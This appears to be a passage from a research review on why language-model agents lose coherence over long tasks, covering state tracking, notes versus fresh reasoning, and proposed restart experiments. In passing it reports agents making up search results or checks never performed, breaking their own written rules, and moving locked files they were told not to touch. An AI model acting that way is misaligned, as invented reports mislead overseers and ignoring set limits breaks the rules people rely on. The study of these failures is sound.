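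A larger reasoning model can also lose track when all the information it needs is still in its context. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) tested gpt-oss-120b on computing MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 dependent tool calls. Tools did the arithmetic, while the model carried four numbers from one call to the next. With the better of two providers, 21 of 34 completed runs gave the correct result. Another 71 runs produced no result, though some of those were abandoned development runs. The most common new error was putting the four numbers in the wrong order after a round, which is a failure of state tracking.

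Pai and Xian then replaced the arithmetic tools with a second copy of the model. This copy made occasional arithmetic mistakes, but a run still failed if the first copy had mixed up its numbers, even after all of these mistakes were corrected. As in the ledger, the two kinds of failure were independent and could occur in the same run.

The runs depended most on whether the model could read its own earlier reasoning. When the harness removed that reasoning between calls, the model started looping or finished too early, usually within the first 12 to 24 steps. The model still failed when Pai and Xian put exactly the same words in its visible replies instead of its separate reasoning channel, so information lost to a memory limit can't be the whole cause. Qwen3 models didn't need their old reasoning and kept accurate running sums after the harness had removed it.

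## The file-lock experiment: stored notes or fresh reasoning?

Written reasoning, which gpt-oss-120b needed to keep and Qwen3 did not, can help an agent in two ways. It lets the model work something out just before it acts, and it leaves notes the agent can reread later. Only the notes are a form of memory. Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, separated these effects in a small file system where locks keep changing. Fresh reasoning before each command prevented most forbidden commands. Keeping old reasoning added little in short runs but more in longer ones.

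### Why state tracking is hard for a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which pass every token through a fixed stack of layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers. Within a layer, the model works on all tokens at once, and each layer can build only on the results of those below it. A longer input gives the model more to process in parallel, but it doesn't allow a longer chain of steps that each depend on the one before.

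Suppose a file starts out locked and its lock flips three times. The file becomes unlocked, then locked, then unlocked again, and each state depends on the one before. A model that has to answer at once must work out the final state from all three events in one pass through its 36 layers. A model that reasons first can write "unlocked" after the first event, read that word back, write "locked" after the second, and so on. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, and the model runs through all its layers again to produce the next one, so no step is harder than working out one flip.

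The model can also work out a lock's state just by counting the flips, in any order, because only an odd number of flips changes the state. *M²RNN* (2026) places this problem in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve however long the input gets. Transformers that answer without writing anything first are limited to the same class.

The shell game has no such shortcut. If someone keeps swapping five cups, the final position of the ball depends on the order of the swaps. Tracking all five cups is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) concludes that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track such games at every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, which most theorists believe but nobody has proved.

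A transformer can overcome this limit by writing out its reasoning. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much reasoning it needs, and *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) summarises their results. Reasoning that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length adds little to what the transformer can solve, but if it grows in proportion to the input, the transformer can solve any problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve in one pass, including the lock and the cups.

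These results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't predict that a model will fail after three flips, but they suggest why notes might matter. To work out the state after 200 events, an agent starting from scratch has to go through all 200, while an agent with a correct note from event 190 has to go through only the last ten.

### Four files and a background job

The agent manages three log files and a report. It has to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. The first message lists which files are locked. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on a random file and reports which file it changed, but not whether the file is now locked. The agent can use a turn to check. A run lasts at most eight turns.

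Every event and command stays in the prompt in all versions of the experiment, and a simple program can recover each lock from them exactly. Forgetting therefore can't explain any of the errors.

Mouseli and Moayedi switched reasoning on or off within the same model. They also varied whether the harness kept only the commands from earlier turns, the commands and the short replies around them, or the full reasoning as well. The table gives the violation rate, which is the share of move or delete attempts that targeted a locked file.

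| Reasons before each command | Kept from earlier turns | Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | Qwen3-8B, 16 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Commands | 22.8% | 15.2% | 28.5% |
| Yes | Commands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 4.6% |
| Yes | Commands and replies | 2.3% | 3.7% | 4.8% |
| Yes | Commands, replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 3.4% | 1.7% |

In the eight-turn runs, reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's violation rate from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3%. Keeping the earlier reasoning lowered it by only 0.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. The reasoning agents archived more files, and the share of runs that met all the goals rose from 44% to about 75%, so they did not reduce violations by avoiding the task. They also checked files about half as often. Reasoning lowered the violation rate at every size of Qwen3 from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, though the reduction at 14 billion was smaller,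 at 11.5 points.

Keeping old reasoning helped Qwen3.5-9B in a way the violation rate doesn't measure. It raised the share of fully successful runs from 53% to 65%, mainly because the agent more often left the report locked at the end.

In most of the errors without reasoning, the agent acted against a fact in its prompt rather than failing to track state. Qwen3-8B tried to move or delete a locked log file 112 times. In 106 of those cases, the last written state of the file was "locked" and the lock had not flipped since, so the agent had nothing to calculate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke its own written rules in YC-Bench in much the same way. But no agent made such an error before the first flip, so the announcements may have disturbed the agent's use of facts that hadn't changed. Mouseli and Moayedi did not test this. Either way, the limit on sequential computation can explain only a small part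 of the 22.8%.

### An accurate table was not enough

If the agent's only problem were working out the state, giving it the state should solve the problem. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved histories for each model and varied what came just before the next command. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Placed before the command | Attempts to move or delete a file | Attempts on a locked file | Violation rate |
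|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43 | 21 | 49% |
| Dots, as many as the tokens in its own reasoning | 58 | 27 | 47% |
| Reasoning from a different run | 28 | 23 | 82% |
| An accurate table of locks and locations | 101 | 32 | 32% |
| Its own reasoning about this history | 52 | 3 | 6% |

The accurate table lowered the violation rate but raised the number of violations from 21 to 32, because the agent moved files far more often. It also checked files 18 times instead of 155. When asked whether a file was locked, the model almost always read the answer correctly from the table, but it still tried to move files listed as locked.

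In the ledger task, an exact reminder before every record prevented all counter errors, but the model only had to add one to the counter. In the file-lock task, it has to apply a rule to the state, and reasoning seems to connect the two. The agent with the table did no reasoning, so the result doesn't show how well a reasoning agent would use the table.

The dots show that extra length alone doesn't help; the content of the reasoning matters. Mouseli and Moayedi tested this further with pairs of histories that differed only in whether one log file started out locked, giving the model the reasoning it had written for the other history. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file when using the reasoning it had written for that history, but it did so in 43 of 114 pairs when given its reasoning for the unlocked version, even though the prompt included the file's true state. Changing the history while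 keeping the reasoning the same altered the decision in at most two pairs.

Changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in the finished reasoning altered just one decision. The agent apparently follows the plan at the end of its reasoning rather than the individual facts in it. Fresh reasoning can therefore hurt as well as help, because a wrong conclusion can override correct evidence that the agent could have reread.

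### Notes that go out of date

Old notes do help an agent that doesn't reason. In another set of 400 saved decisions, keeping the earlier replies and reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violations from 21 to 5 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 39 to 5. Some of the reduction came from the agent doing less. Qwen3.5-9B made only 24 correct moves with its old reasoning, compared with 67 when it reasoned afresh and had only its old commands.

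To test the effect of an outdated note, Mouseli and Moayedi found points where an earlier reply had correctly noted whether a file was locked and nothing had happened to the file since. The model then chose its next command twice, once with the original history and once with a new announcement that the lock had flipped. In 75 of these cases, the note listed the file as unlocked, so moving it was correct before the flip and forbidden afterwards. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B moved the file.

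| Agent | Note still correct | After the lock flips |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, commands only | 10 of 75 | 10 of 75 |
| No reasoning, notes kept | 36 of 75 | 31 of 75 |
| Reasoning, commands only | 36 of 75 | 19 of 75 |
| Reasoning, notes kept | 52 of 75 | 21 of 75 |

When the agent did not reason, keeping the notes raised unsafe moves from 10 to 31. The same notes had raised correct moves from 10 to 36. The agent largely did what the notes suggested, whether or not they were still true.

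The agent with neither notes nor reasoning made the fewest unsafe moves, but it moved the file equally rarely whether or not the lock was announced, so it wasn't responding to the lock. A better measure than the number of unsafe moves is how much the announcement changes an agent's behaviour. With notes and reasoning, the agent moved the file in 52 of 75 cases without the announcement and 21 of 75 with it, a drop of 41 percentage points. With notes alone, it went from 36 of 75 to 31 of 75, a drop of 7 points.

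Another 75 cases tested the opposite change, in which a locked file became unlocked. Across all 150 cases, when the models had their notes, Qwen3-8B's average response in the right direction was 0.33 with reasoning and 0.07 without. Qwen3.5-9B's was 0.31 with reasoning and 0.11 without. After reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B moved a newly locked file only once, and in 36 of 75 cases it sensibly checked the file first.

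Qwen3-8B's 21 remaining errors are real failures of state tracking. In each, the file's lock had already flipped earlier in the run, and the model's reasoning ended with the wrong state. In eleven of them, the model noted that the lock had flipped "again" but still concluded that the file was unlocked. It may have treated two similar announcements as one. When Mouseli and Moayedi labelled each announcement with the command it followed, unsafe moves fell from 26 to 13. The unlabelled version gave 26 in this session instead of 21, which shows how much repeated runs can differ. An agent with many similar water orders in its history might benefit from the same kind of label.

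The model also relied on old information when answering direct questions. Mouseli and Moayedi scored the answers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.99 when the last written state still held, but 0.28 when later flips had made it wrong. A score that far below chance means the model favoured the outdated state. With reasoning, it reached 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 with or without reasoning, so reasoning doesn't always help a model recover the state.

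The researchers inserted most of the announcements in the outdated-note test, since only 23 of Qwen3-8B's 150 cases already contained one. Each test also covered only one decision, whereas an agent that made an unsafe move in a real run might notice the mistake on its next turn.

### Longer runs and skipped steps

The title *Computation, Not Memory* fits the eight-turn runs better than the sixteen-turn ones. With sixteen turns and seven flips, the reasoning agent's violation rate was 4.6% with fresh reasoning alone and 1.7% when it kept all its earlier reasoning, a drop of about three-fifths. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 5.1 points. The share of fully successful runs rose from 67% to 75%. Keeping only the short replies did not reduce violations.

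Two run lengths are not enough to establish a trend, and sixteen turns is very short compared with a year in business. The direction makes sense, though, because an agent that starts from its last conclusion has fewer events to go through. In the eight-turn runs, Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters of reasoning per turn without its old reasoning and about 3,600 with it. Mouseli and Moayedi point out that old reasoning may matter more when a harness drops or summarises earlier events. In their experiment the agent could always go back to the original events, which an agent with a truncated history can't do.

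An older test shows directly how much a model can gain from starting partway through a task. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) describes a game with ten boxes and ten keys, in which each step opens one box and takes one key. The model had to list all 20 facts about which boxes were open and which keys the player held. Yang then skipped some early steps and started the model from the state they would have produced. This state was more complex, with several boxes already open, but fewer changes followed.

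| How the prompt described the state | Worked examples in the prompt | All 20 facts correct, full sequence | All 20 facts correct, early steps skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 2 | 22% | 46% |
| Ordinary words | 5 | 36% | 60% |
| Made-up symbols | 2 | 19% | 48% |
| Made-up symbols | 5 | 52% | 54% |

Starting later clearly helped in three of the four comparisons, which suggests that the number of changes is harder for the model to handle than the complexity of the state. If complexity were the main problem, starting later should have made the results worse. Skipping steps also shortens the text, so length may have contributed, although no run had more than ten steps. As errors built up, the model increasingly changed facts that the latest step hadn't touched, or carried forward its earlier mistakes.

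*Can You Follow Me?* (Yang and Ettinger, 2023) tested the 2023 version of ChatGPT with the whole dialogue in context, so we can infer little about current agents from the percentages. The design is still useful because it amounts to compaction with a perfect summary.

### When old reasoning made the difference

Pai and Xian found old reasoning far more important than Mouseli and Moayedi did. They call it the largest factor in whether gpt-oss-120b completed the MD5 calculation, though they give no success rate for the runs without it.

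The difference may come from the models' formats. The standard software for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 removes earlier reasoning before each turn, so these models normally work without it. Moving gpt-oss-120b's reasoning into its visible replies didn't help, perhaps because the model depended on having it in the usual place.

Removing old reasoning can also stop a model from producing new reasoning. In a plain-text version of the file task, Qwen3-8B wrote almost no reasoning on 87% of turns when its history showed only commands, compared with 13% when its history included reasoning. Its violation rate was 17.7% with only commands and 7.6% with reasoning included. The model was copying the format of its earlier turns, as Gemma3 did in the running-sum experiment. Pai and Xian did not test whether gpt-oss-120b does the same, but if it does, the apparent memory loss in the MD5 test was partly a loss of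 new reasoning.

When gpt-oss-120b kept its reasoning, it was very reliable on each call. Its 21 correct results in 34 completed runs imply an accuracy of about 99.75% per call, assuming that every call is equally likely to go wrong and that any error makes the final result wrong. Counting the runs without a result as failures lowers the estimate to about 99.2%.

Not all the errors were random, however. In seven long runs the model jumped from round 39 of the calculation to round 48, which it never did in a successful run. MD5 has four blocks of 16 rounds, and the skipped rounds are the second half of the third block. An error that keeps occurring in the same place doesn't fit a constant error rate or gradual forgetting. The model may have lost its place among very similar rounds.

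### Could false delivery beliefs be the same kind of failure?

The false beliefs about deliveries in Vending-Bench look like outdated notes. The Claude 3.5 Haiku agent was right that its goods were missing when it checked, but that finding became false when they arrived. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent recovered by comparing two dates, the kind of fresh reasoning that helped in the file task.

On this hypothesis, the agents had the evidence they needed but didn't use it to revise an earlier conclusion. That would help explain why giving them more memory helped little. It also fits the fact that newer models handle late deliveries better, since most of them reason before they act, although they have improved in many other ways too.

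The file-lock experiment is an imperfect comparison for Vending-Bench. When a lock flips, it has a definite new state, and the agent reads an announcement each time. In Vending-Bench, the first mistake usually came before the delivery, so no event had made an old belief false. The agent had assumed the delivery had already happened, which is more like ChatGPT changing the state of boxes that nobody had touched.

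Fresh reasoning might not have helped these agents either. Some of them wrote long explanations of their actions, and those explanations started from the false belief. The swapped-reasoning test shows that a model can follow mistaken reasoning even when its prompt contains the correct fact. An agent that starts each morning by reasoning about a delivery it wrongly believes failed could keep threatening its supplier even when the delivery notice is in its prompt.

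A single wrong value can affect many later steps, just as a false belief about a delivery can. *Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) traced the errors in one 64-step calculation in which later results depended on earlier ones. Nineteen errors were failures to supply a value that the step needed, and another 26 came from building on results that were already wrong. None were new mistakes in the calculation itself.

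## Comparing the cases, and the experiments that would separate the explanations

The eight cases differ in how long the agents ran, whether they could still see the facts they needed, and what the researchers changed.

| Case | Length | Needed facts still visible? | What researchers varied | Which explanations gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench | Up to 2,000 messages | Usually, at the first mistake | Window size, for one model | State tracking gains as the first cause; the timing test settles little about memory |
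| Later business simulations | Up to about 6,000 messages | Often only through notes or lookups | Agent framework, in one study | The claim that a small window always causes collapse loses |
| YC-Bench | Hundreds of turns | Often, in notes or client records | Window size, for four models | Forgetting gains a little, but agents also ignored rules in plain view |
| Added memory systems | Varies by task | In some tests | Memory system, context size | Forgetting gains where a task needs old facts |
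| Padded problems | One answer | Yes | Amount and kind of irrelevant text | Length degradation gains, mainly for small models |
| Running sum | Usually 100 turns | Yes | Share of wrong answers in the history | Self-conditioning gains without reasoning and loses with it |
| Ledger | 400 steps | Yes | Text added before each record | A constant error rate loses for recognising duplicates |
| File locks | 8 or 16 turns | Yes | Reasoning before acting, old reasoning kept | State tracking gains, and so does failure to apply known facts |

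Most runs in the top half of the table are long enough for facts to leave the context window, but researchers mostly observed them without changing one cause at a time. In the four experiments in the bottom half, researchers controlled the causes and kept every needed fact in the context window, but they mostly used short tasks and small open models. These experiments show that models can fail without forgetting anything, but they can't show how often forgetting causes failures in long runs.

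None of the four measured collapse either. The test by Fox and colleagues comes closest to connecting the two halves. They shrank an agent's context with and without a complete log, but they measured game scores.

### Why common remedies fit several explanations

Shortening the window reduces the context length and also removes old mistakes, so an improvement is consistent with both length degradation and self-conditioning, as in the earlier window tests. If forgetting also matters, the shorter window does some harm that the overall improvement hides. A short window doesn't guarantee coherence either, since Backlund and Petersson saw GPT-4o mini's performance decline over the run even at 10,000 tokens.

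An exact reminder is just as ambiguous. Telling the shop's agent "63 bottles on the shelf, 40 more due on day 15" restores a fact that may have left the context window or been overlooked in it. It also saves the agent from having to work out those figures from an order, a partial delivery and forty sales. If the agent then did better, the original problem could have been forgetting, length degradation, lossy memory or poor state tracking.

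The useful reminders that Wu and colleagues describe had at least five kinds of content, including task rules, facts about the software, failed attempts and the causes of earlier bugs, so an overall gain can't be credited to any one of them. Failures are hard to interpret too, because the failure of a badly written reminder is little evidence of whether a good one would have worked. Some of their reminders presented a guess with too much confidence, or raised a needless concern that led the agent to make extra checks.

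### Contrasts on which the explanations disagree

A better test changes one thing and keeps the length of the input the same. For the shop, the experimenter could put the original messages back into the history: a starting stock of 23 bottles, an order for 120, a delivery of 80 and 40 sales. A second condition would give only the result, that 63 bottles are on the shelf and 40 are still due, and fill the remaining space with neutral text. Either version should help an agent that has merely forgotten the messages, but only the result should help one that can't track state. Both blocks should go where the old messages used to be, because agents are more likely to use text at the end of the input.

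Both versions may fail to help. In the file-lock experiment by Mouseli and Moayedi, models given an accurate table still tried to move locked files. If an agent with the correct stock figure still orders too much water, the problem is how it uses that information.

To test self-conditioning, the experimenter replaces the agent's wrong turns with correct ones of the same length. Sinha and colleagues found that models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but got worse as the share of errors rose. For these models, the test clearly separated the effect of errors from that of length, which did little harm.

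An agent that acts on a world is harder to test this way, because correcting a statement such as "no water has arrived" also gives it information it needs. The experimenter should therefore correct only mistakes that no longer affect the task, such as a wrong total for a product the shop has stopped selling. The edited history must also match the world, since Pakhomov and colleagues found that agents did worse when an edited history hid an error that was still in the environment.

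The test for length compares two groups of runs that continue from the same shortened history, one of them with irrelevant text in place of what was cut. Both groups have lost the same facts and the same old errors, so a difference between them comes from the added text. The position of that text matters. Serval broke the ledger counter by putting a block just before the current record, even though the model otherwise handled that total length well. The amount matters too, and its effect depends on the model. In experiments by Du and colleagues, around 7,000 tokens of essays cut Llama's accuracy on simple sums by 59 points, while GPT-4o lost nothing on the same sums with 30,000 blank tokens.

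Finally, the experimenter can replace the agent's notes with complete, current ones in the same place and format. In one YC-Bench run that He and colleagues describe, Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped updating its scratchpad, which still showed a balance of $152,000 when the company's actual balance had fallen to −$3,000. Replacing the notes would fix that problem, but it would help Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Vending-Bench only if the harness also displayed them, because that model never opened its notes.

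The table gives the expected effect of each change on the number of collapses. The filler column compares a padded short history with an unpadded one.

| Explanation | Original events restored | Current state supplied | Old errors corrected | Filler added | Notes made perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgetting | Fewer | Fewer | No change | No change | Fewer, if read |
| Length degradation | Little change | Little change | No change | More | Little change |
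| Lossy memory | Fewer, unless a false note prevails | Fewer, unless a false note prevails | No change | No change | Fewer, if read |
| Self-conditioning | No change | No change | Fewer | No change | No change |
| State tracking | No change | Fewer | No change | No change | Fewer, if they give the current state |
| Accumulated rare mistakes | No change | No change | No change | No change | No change |

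Forgetting and lossy memory have similar rows because they usually occur together, when a fact leaves the context window and the agent can't recover it from its notes. But a false note can cause an error even when nothing has been forgotten. If the agent has the supplier's original message in its context window and still follows an outdated note, restoring more messages won't help, but correcting the note will.

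The last row needs a different test, which is to restart runs, unedited, from shortly before a collapse and from a similar point in runs that stayed coherent. If a collapse begins with a rare random slip, rerunning the same stretch will usually avoid it, so the first group should fail no more often than the second. If the first group fails much more often, something in the saved history, the notes or the state of the business was already raising the risk.

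### Where errors enter

How far back a restart should go depends on when the run first went wrong. Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs to the earliest error that contributed to the failure. In the larger collection, that error occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run's length. At those proportions, the error in a 2,000-step run would occur near step 360 and the failure would become visible more than 1,300 steps later, although the runs they studied were much shorter.

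People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of these runs. Wang and colleagues identified the same step in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When their step was earlier, the agent's plan or list of facts usually already contained a wrong assumption, which the agent acted on at the decisive step.

The largest category, 42% of the failures, began with a wrong decision made with adequate information, which by definition is not a memory failure. In another 26%, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it never performed, and in 11% it misread or dropped an observation it had received. The scheme has no category for facts that had left the context window, so it can't be used to measure how many failures forgetting caused.

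Of the 68 runs that contained evidence against the error, 32 already had it when the error occurred, so it might have prevented the mistake. In the other 36, the evidence appeared only afterwards, too late to prevent the error but in time for the agent to recover.

Noticing a problem didn't lead to recovery. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, and agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. When agents made a new plan, they typically changed their next action but kept the underlying false belief.

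Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, they judged that the restored agent would have repeated the error, because the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping. Nobody reran the agents to check these judgements.

### A restart experiment

None of the studies discussed has carried out the design proposed below. It uses two save points in each run, one to study what starts a failure and the other what prevents recovery.

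1. Run an agent in many different simulated markets. At every step, save the model's full input, its notes and the state of the simulation.
2. Select the runs that collapsed, by a definition fixed in advance, such as 100 turns without useful action while work was waiting. In each one, keep an early save from just before the first consequential error and a late save from after the error but before the collapse.
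3. Restart both saves under eight conditions: unchanged, with a neutral block of text, with the original events, with the current state, with old errors corrected, with a short history, with a short history plus filler, and with perfect notes.
4. Let every restart continue to the end of the simulated year. Have people who don't know the condition score false beliefs, recovery and the final outcome.
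5. Restart the runs that stayed coherent from similar points, without changes, to see how often a restart fails by chance.

At the late save, the conditions that correct old errors must leave the first consequential error in place to test whether the agent can recover from it.

Comparing fresh runs would be simpler, but agents in separate runs soon make different choices and face different problems. Mouseli and Moayedi gave this reason for testing their models on saved histories as well as in full runs.

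The scorers can identify false beliefs by comparing what the agent writes with the simulator's records. In one Vending-Bench run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it had only a few dollars left when it still had about half of its starting money. An agent recovers when it drops such a belief and returns to useful work, and the time this takes is also worth recording. The final outcome needs separate scores for collapse and money, because an agent with no daily fee to pay can sit idle for months without losing money. When Backlund and Petersson removed the fee, GPT-4o mini sold no more than before and seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day.

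YC-Bench's simulator suits this experiment because the same action in the same situation always has the same result, so only the model's choices can differ after a restart. In Vending-Bench, the generated emails and random noise in sales could make two restarts diverge even if the agent acted identically. However, many agents failed in YC-Bench because of poor business decisions, so the task would need changes that make collapse more common, such as late deliveries.

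The best of the newest models rarely collapse in these simulations, so researchers would have to run the experiment with weaker models or under harder conditions. The results might not apply to the models that people use.

### How many runs it would take

Suppose 60% of unchanged restarts collapse and a researcher wants to detect a fall to 30%. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates and *p̄* for their average, a standard formula gives the number of runs needed in each condition:

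*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real fall of this size at 80%. With rates of 0.6 and 0.3, *n* is about 42. Vending-Bench had only five runs per configuration, so an exact test would detect the same fall only about 8% of the time, because a significant result would have to be at least as lopsided as four collapses against none.

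Smaller effects take many more runs to detect. A fall from 60% to 45% requires about 173 runs per condition. Testing several explanations also calls for a stricter threshold, since each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. For five comparisons, the simplest correction raises the requirement from 42 runs per condition to about 63.

Many entries in the table of predictions are "no change", which is harder to confirm than a change. If two conditions with 42 runs each both had a collapse rate of 60%, the 95% interval for the difference would still extend about 21 percentage points either way. Researchers should decide beforehand how small a difference counts as no change. In one test, Serval instead treated the lack of a significant rise in errors as a sign of repair, and later pointed out that a smaller study would pass such a test more easily.

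The 42 must be separate original runs, because restarts from one save share the same notes, history and market, and so tend to end the same way. Suppose half of all saves lead to collapse 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. Restarting a single save many times would give a collapse rate close to 90% or 30%, not the 60% average.

Statisticians describe this with the correlation *ρ* between restarts of the same run. The effective number of independent runs is

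*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

where *m* is the number of restarts. In this example *ρ* is 0.375, so 42 restarts of one run are worth fewer than three independent runs. Ten restarts from each of 42 runs are worth about 96. Extra restarts do help, but far less than extra runs.

In the extreme case, repeated measurements add no evidence. With randomness switched off, Serval ran five ledger sequences three times each, and each sequence produced the same number of errors every time. Counting these as 15 independent runs would triple the apparent evidence. Mouseli and Moayedi's 400 saved decisions for Qwen3-8B came from only 144 runs, and they avoided this mistake by resampling whole runs to calculate their margins of error.

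When every condition uses the same saves, differences between runs affect all conditions alike. A paired analysis can take advantage of this and would usually need fewer than 42 runs, but it can't make one run representative of the rest. If that run collapsed because of an outdated note, perfect notes will look like a cure, even if most other runs collapsed for a different reason.

If 60% of the original runs collapse, getting 42 collapsed runs takes about 70 attempts. Restarting each collapsed run from two saves under eight conditions takes 672 restarts, and unchanged restarts of the 28 coherent runs add 56. At the average cost per run He and colleagues report for YC-Bench, the whole experiment would cost about $14,000 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $1,500 with Gemini 3 Flash. The actual cost would be somewhat lower, because a restart covers only part of a run.

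### What existing logs can show

If the logs of existing runs contain the exact text the model read at each step, researchers could first use them to check whether errors become more likely after the harness starts dropping history. For each run, they would record the step of the first truncation and the step of the first consequential error.

Comparing error counts before and after truncation would be misleading, because runs can spend far more steps in one period than in the other. Suppose 40 runs start to lose history at step 50. Four have already made their first error by then, and 18 more make theirs later. The runs spent about 1,900 error-free steps before truncation and 9,000 after it, so the hazard of a first error is about 0.2% per step in both periods. The larger count after truncation therefore doesn't show that truncation raises the error rate.

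The hazard can also mislead, because a mix of sturdy and fragile runs can make the average hazard seem to fall, as in Zhao's example of easy and hard tasks. This could hide harm from truncation. A better test is to compare runs of the same model at the same step, when some have begun to lose history and others, which wrote less, have not. Any harm from forgetting may still come long after the first truncation.

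The second check, suggested earlier for Vending-Bench, is whether the message that contradicted the first error was still in the model's input. If it was, forgetting did not cause that error. If the message was only in a note that the agent never opened, the memory was lossy. If it was in neither place, forgetting is a good candidate, though the agent might have ignored the message even if it had still been in the input.

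This check needs successful decisions for comparison. Suppose 1,000 decisions depend on an old fact, which is visible in 800 of them and missing in the other 200, and the agent gets eight wrong in each group. The error rate is 1% with the fact and 4% without it. Looking only at the errors would hide this difference, because half of them happened with the fact in view. The findings of Wang and colleagues have this limitation, since all 95 runs they analyzed failed. Agents in successful runs may also have ignored plenty of evidence without doing any harm.

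Logs can show which runs are worth restarting and at which steps, but they can't prove the cause of a collapse, because a decision that relies on an older fact may be harder in other ways.

### When two causes work together

A collapse requires both a first error and a failure to recover from it. If 80% of runs contain a serious error, and 75% of those never recover, then 60% collapse. Halving either figure lowers the collapse rate to 30%, so researchers who record only the final outcome couldn't tell which stage had changed.

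Poor state tracking could have caused the false delivery beliefs in Vending-Bench, and forgetting or self-conditioning could then have prevented recovery. If so, restoring the supplier's email at the early save would change little, because the agent could still see it, but restoring it at the late save could let the agent recover. The conclusion from an experiment with only one save point would therefore depend on where that point was.

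Two remedies can also overlap. Old notes prevented most of Qwen3-8B's forbidden commands when it acted without reasoning, but when it reasoned first, they only cut the rate from 0.5 per 100 decisions to zero. Mouseli and Moayedi estimate that the notes prevented 3.5 more forbidden commands per 100 decisions without reasoning than with it, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 5.9. The benefit measured in a study would therefore depend on whether its agents reason before acting.

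Detecting such an overlap takes an experiment with all four combinations: neither remedy, each one alone, and both. Finding an interaction takes about four times as many runs as finding a single effect of the same size, so it makes sense to test only the most promising pair, such as restored events and corrected errors.

Sometimes one remedy isn't enough. In 34 of their 95 runs, Wang et al. found a second, independent error that contributed to the failure. He et al. describe coherence as a chain in which the agent must notice a fact, record it, retrieve it and act on it. If each link worked 90% of the time, the whole chain would work about 66% of the time. Perfecting any one link, such as recording, would raise this only to 73%.

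Collapses can't always be divided into a share caused by memory and a share caused by state tracking. If an agent collapses only when it misjudges a delivery and has also lost the email that would correct it, preventing either problem prevents the collapse, so each problem would account for all of the failures.
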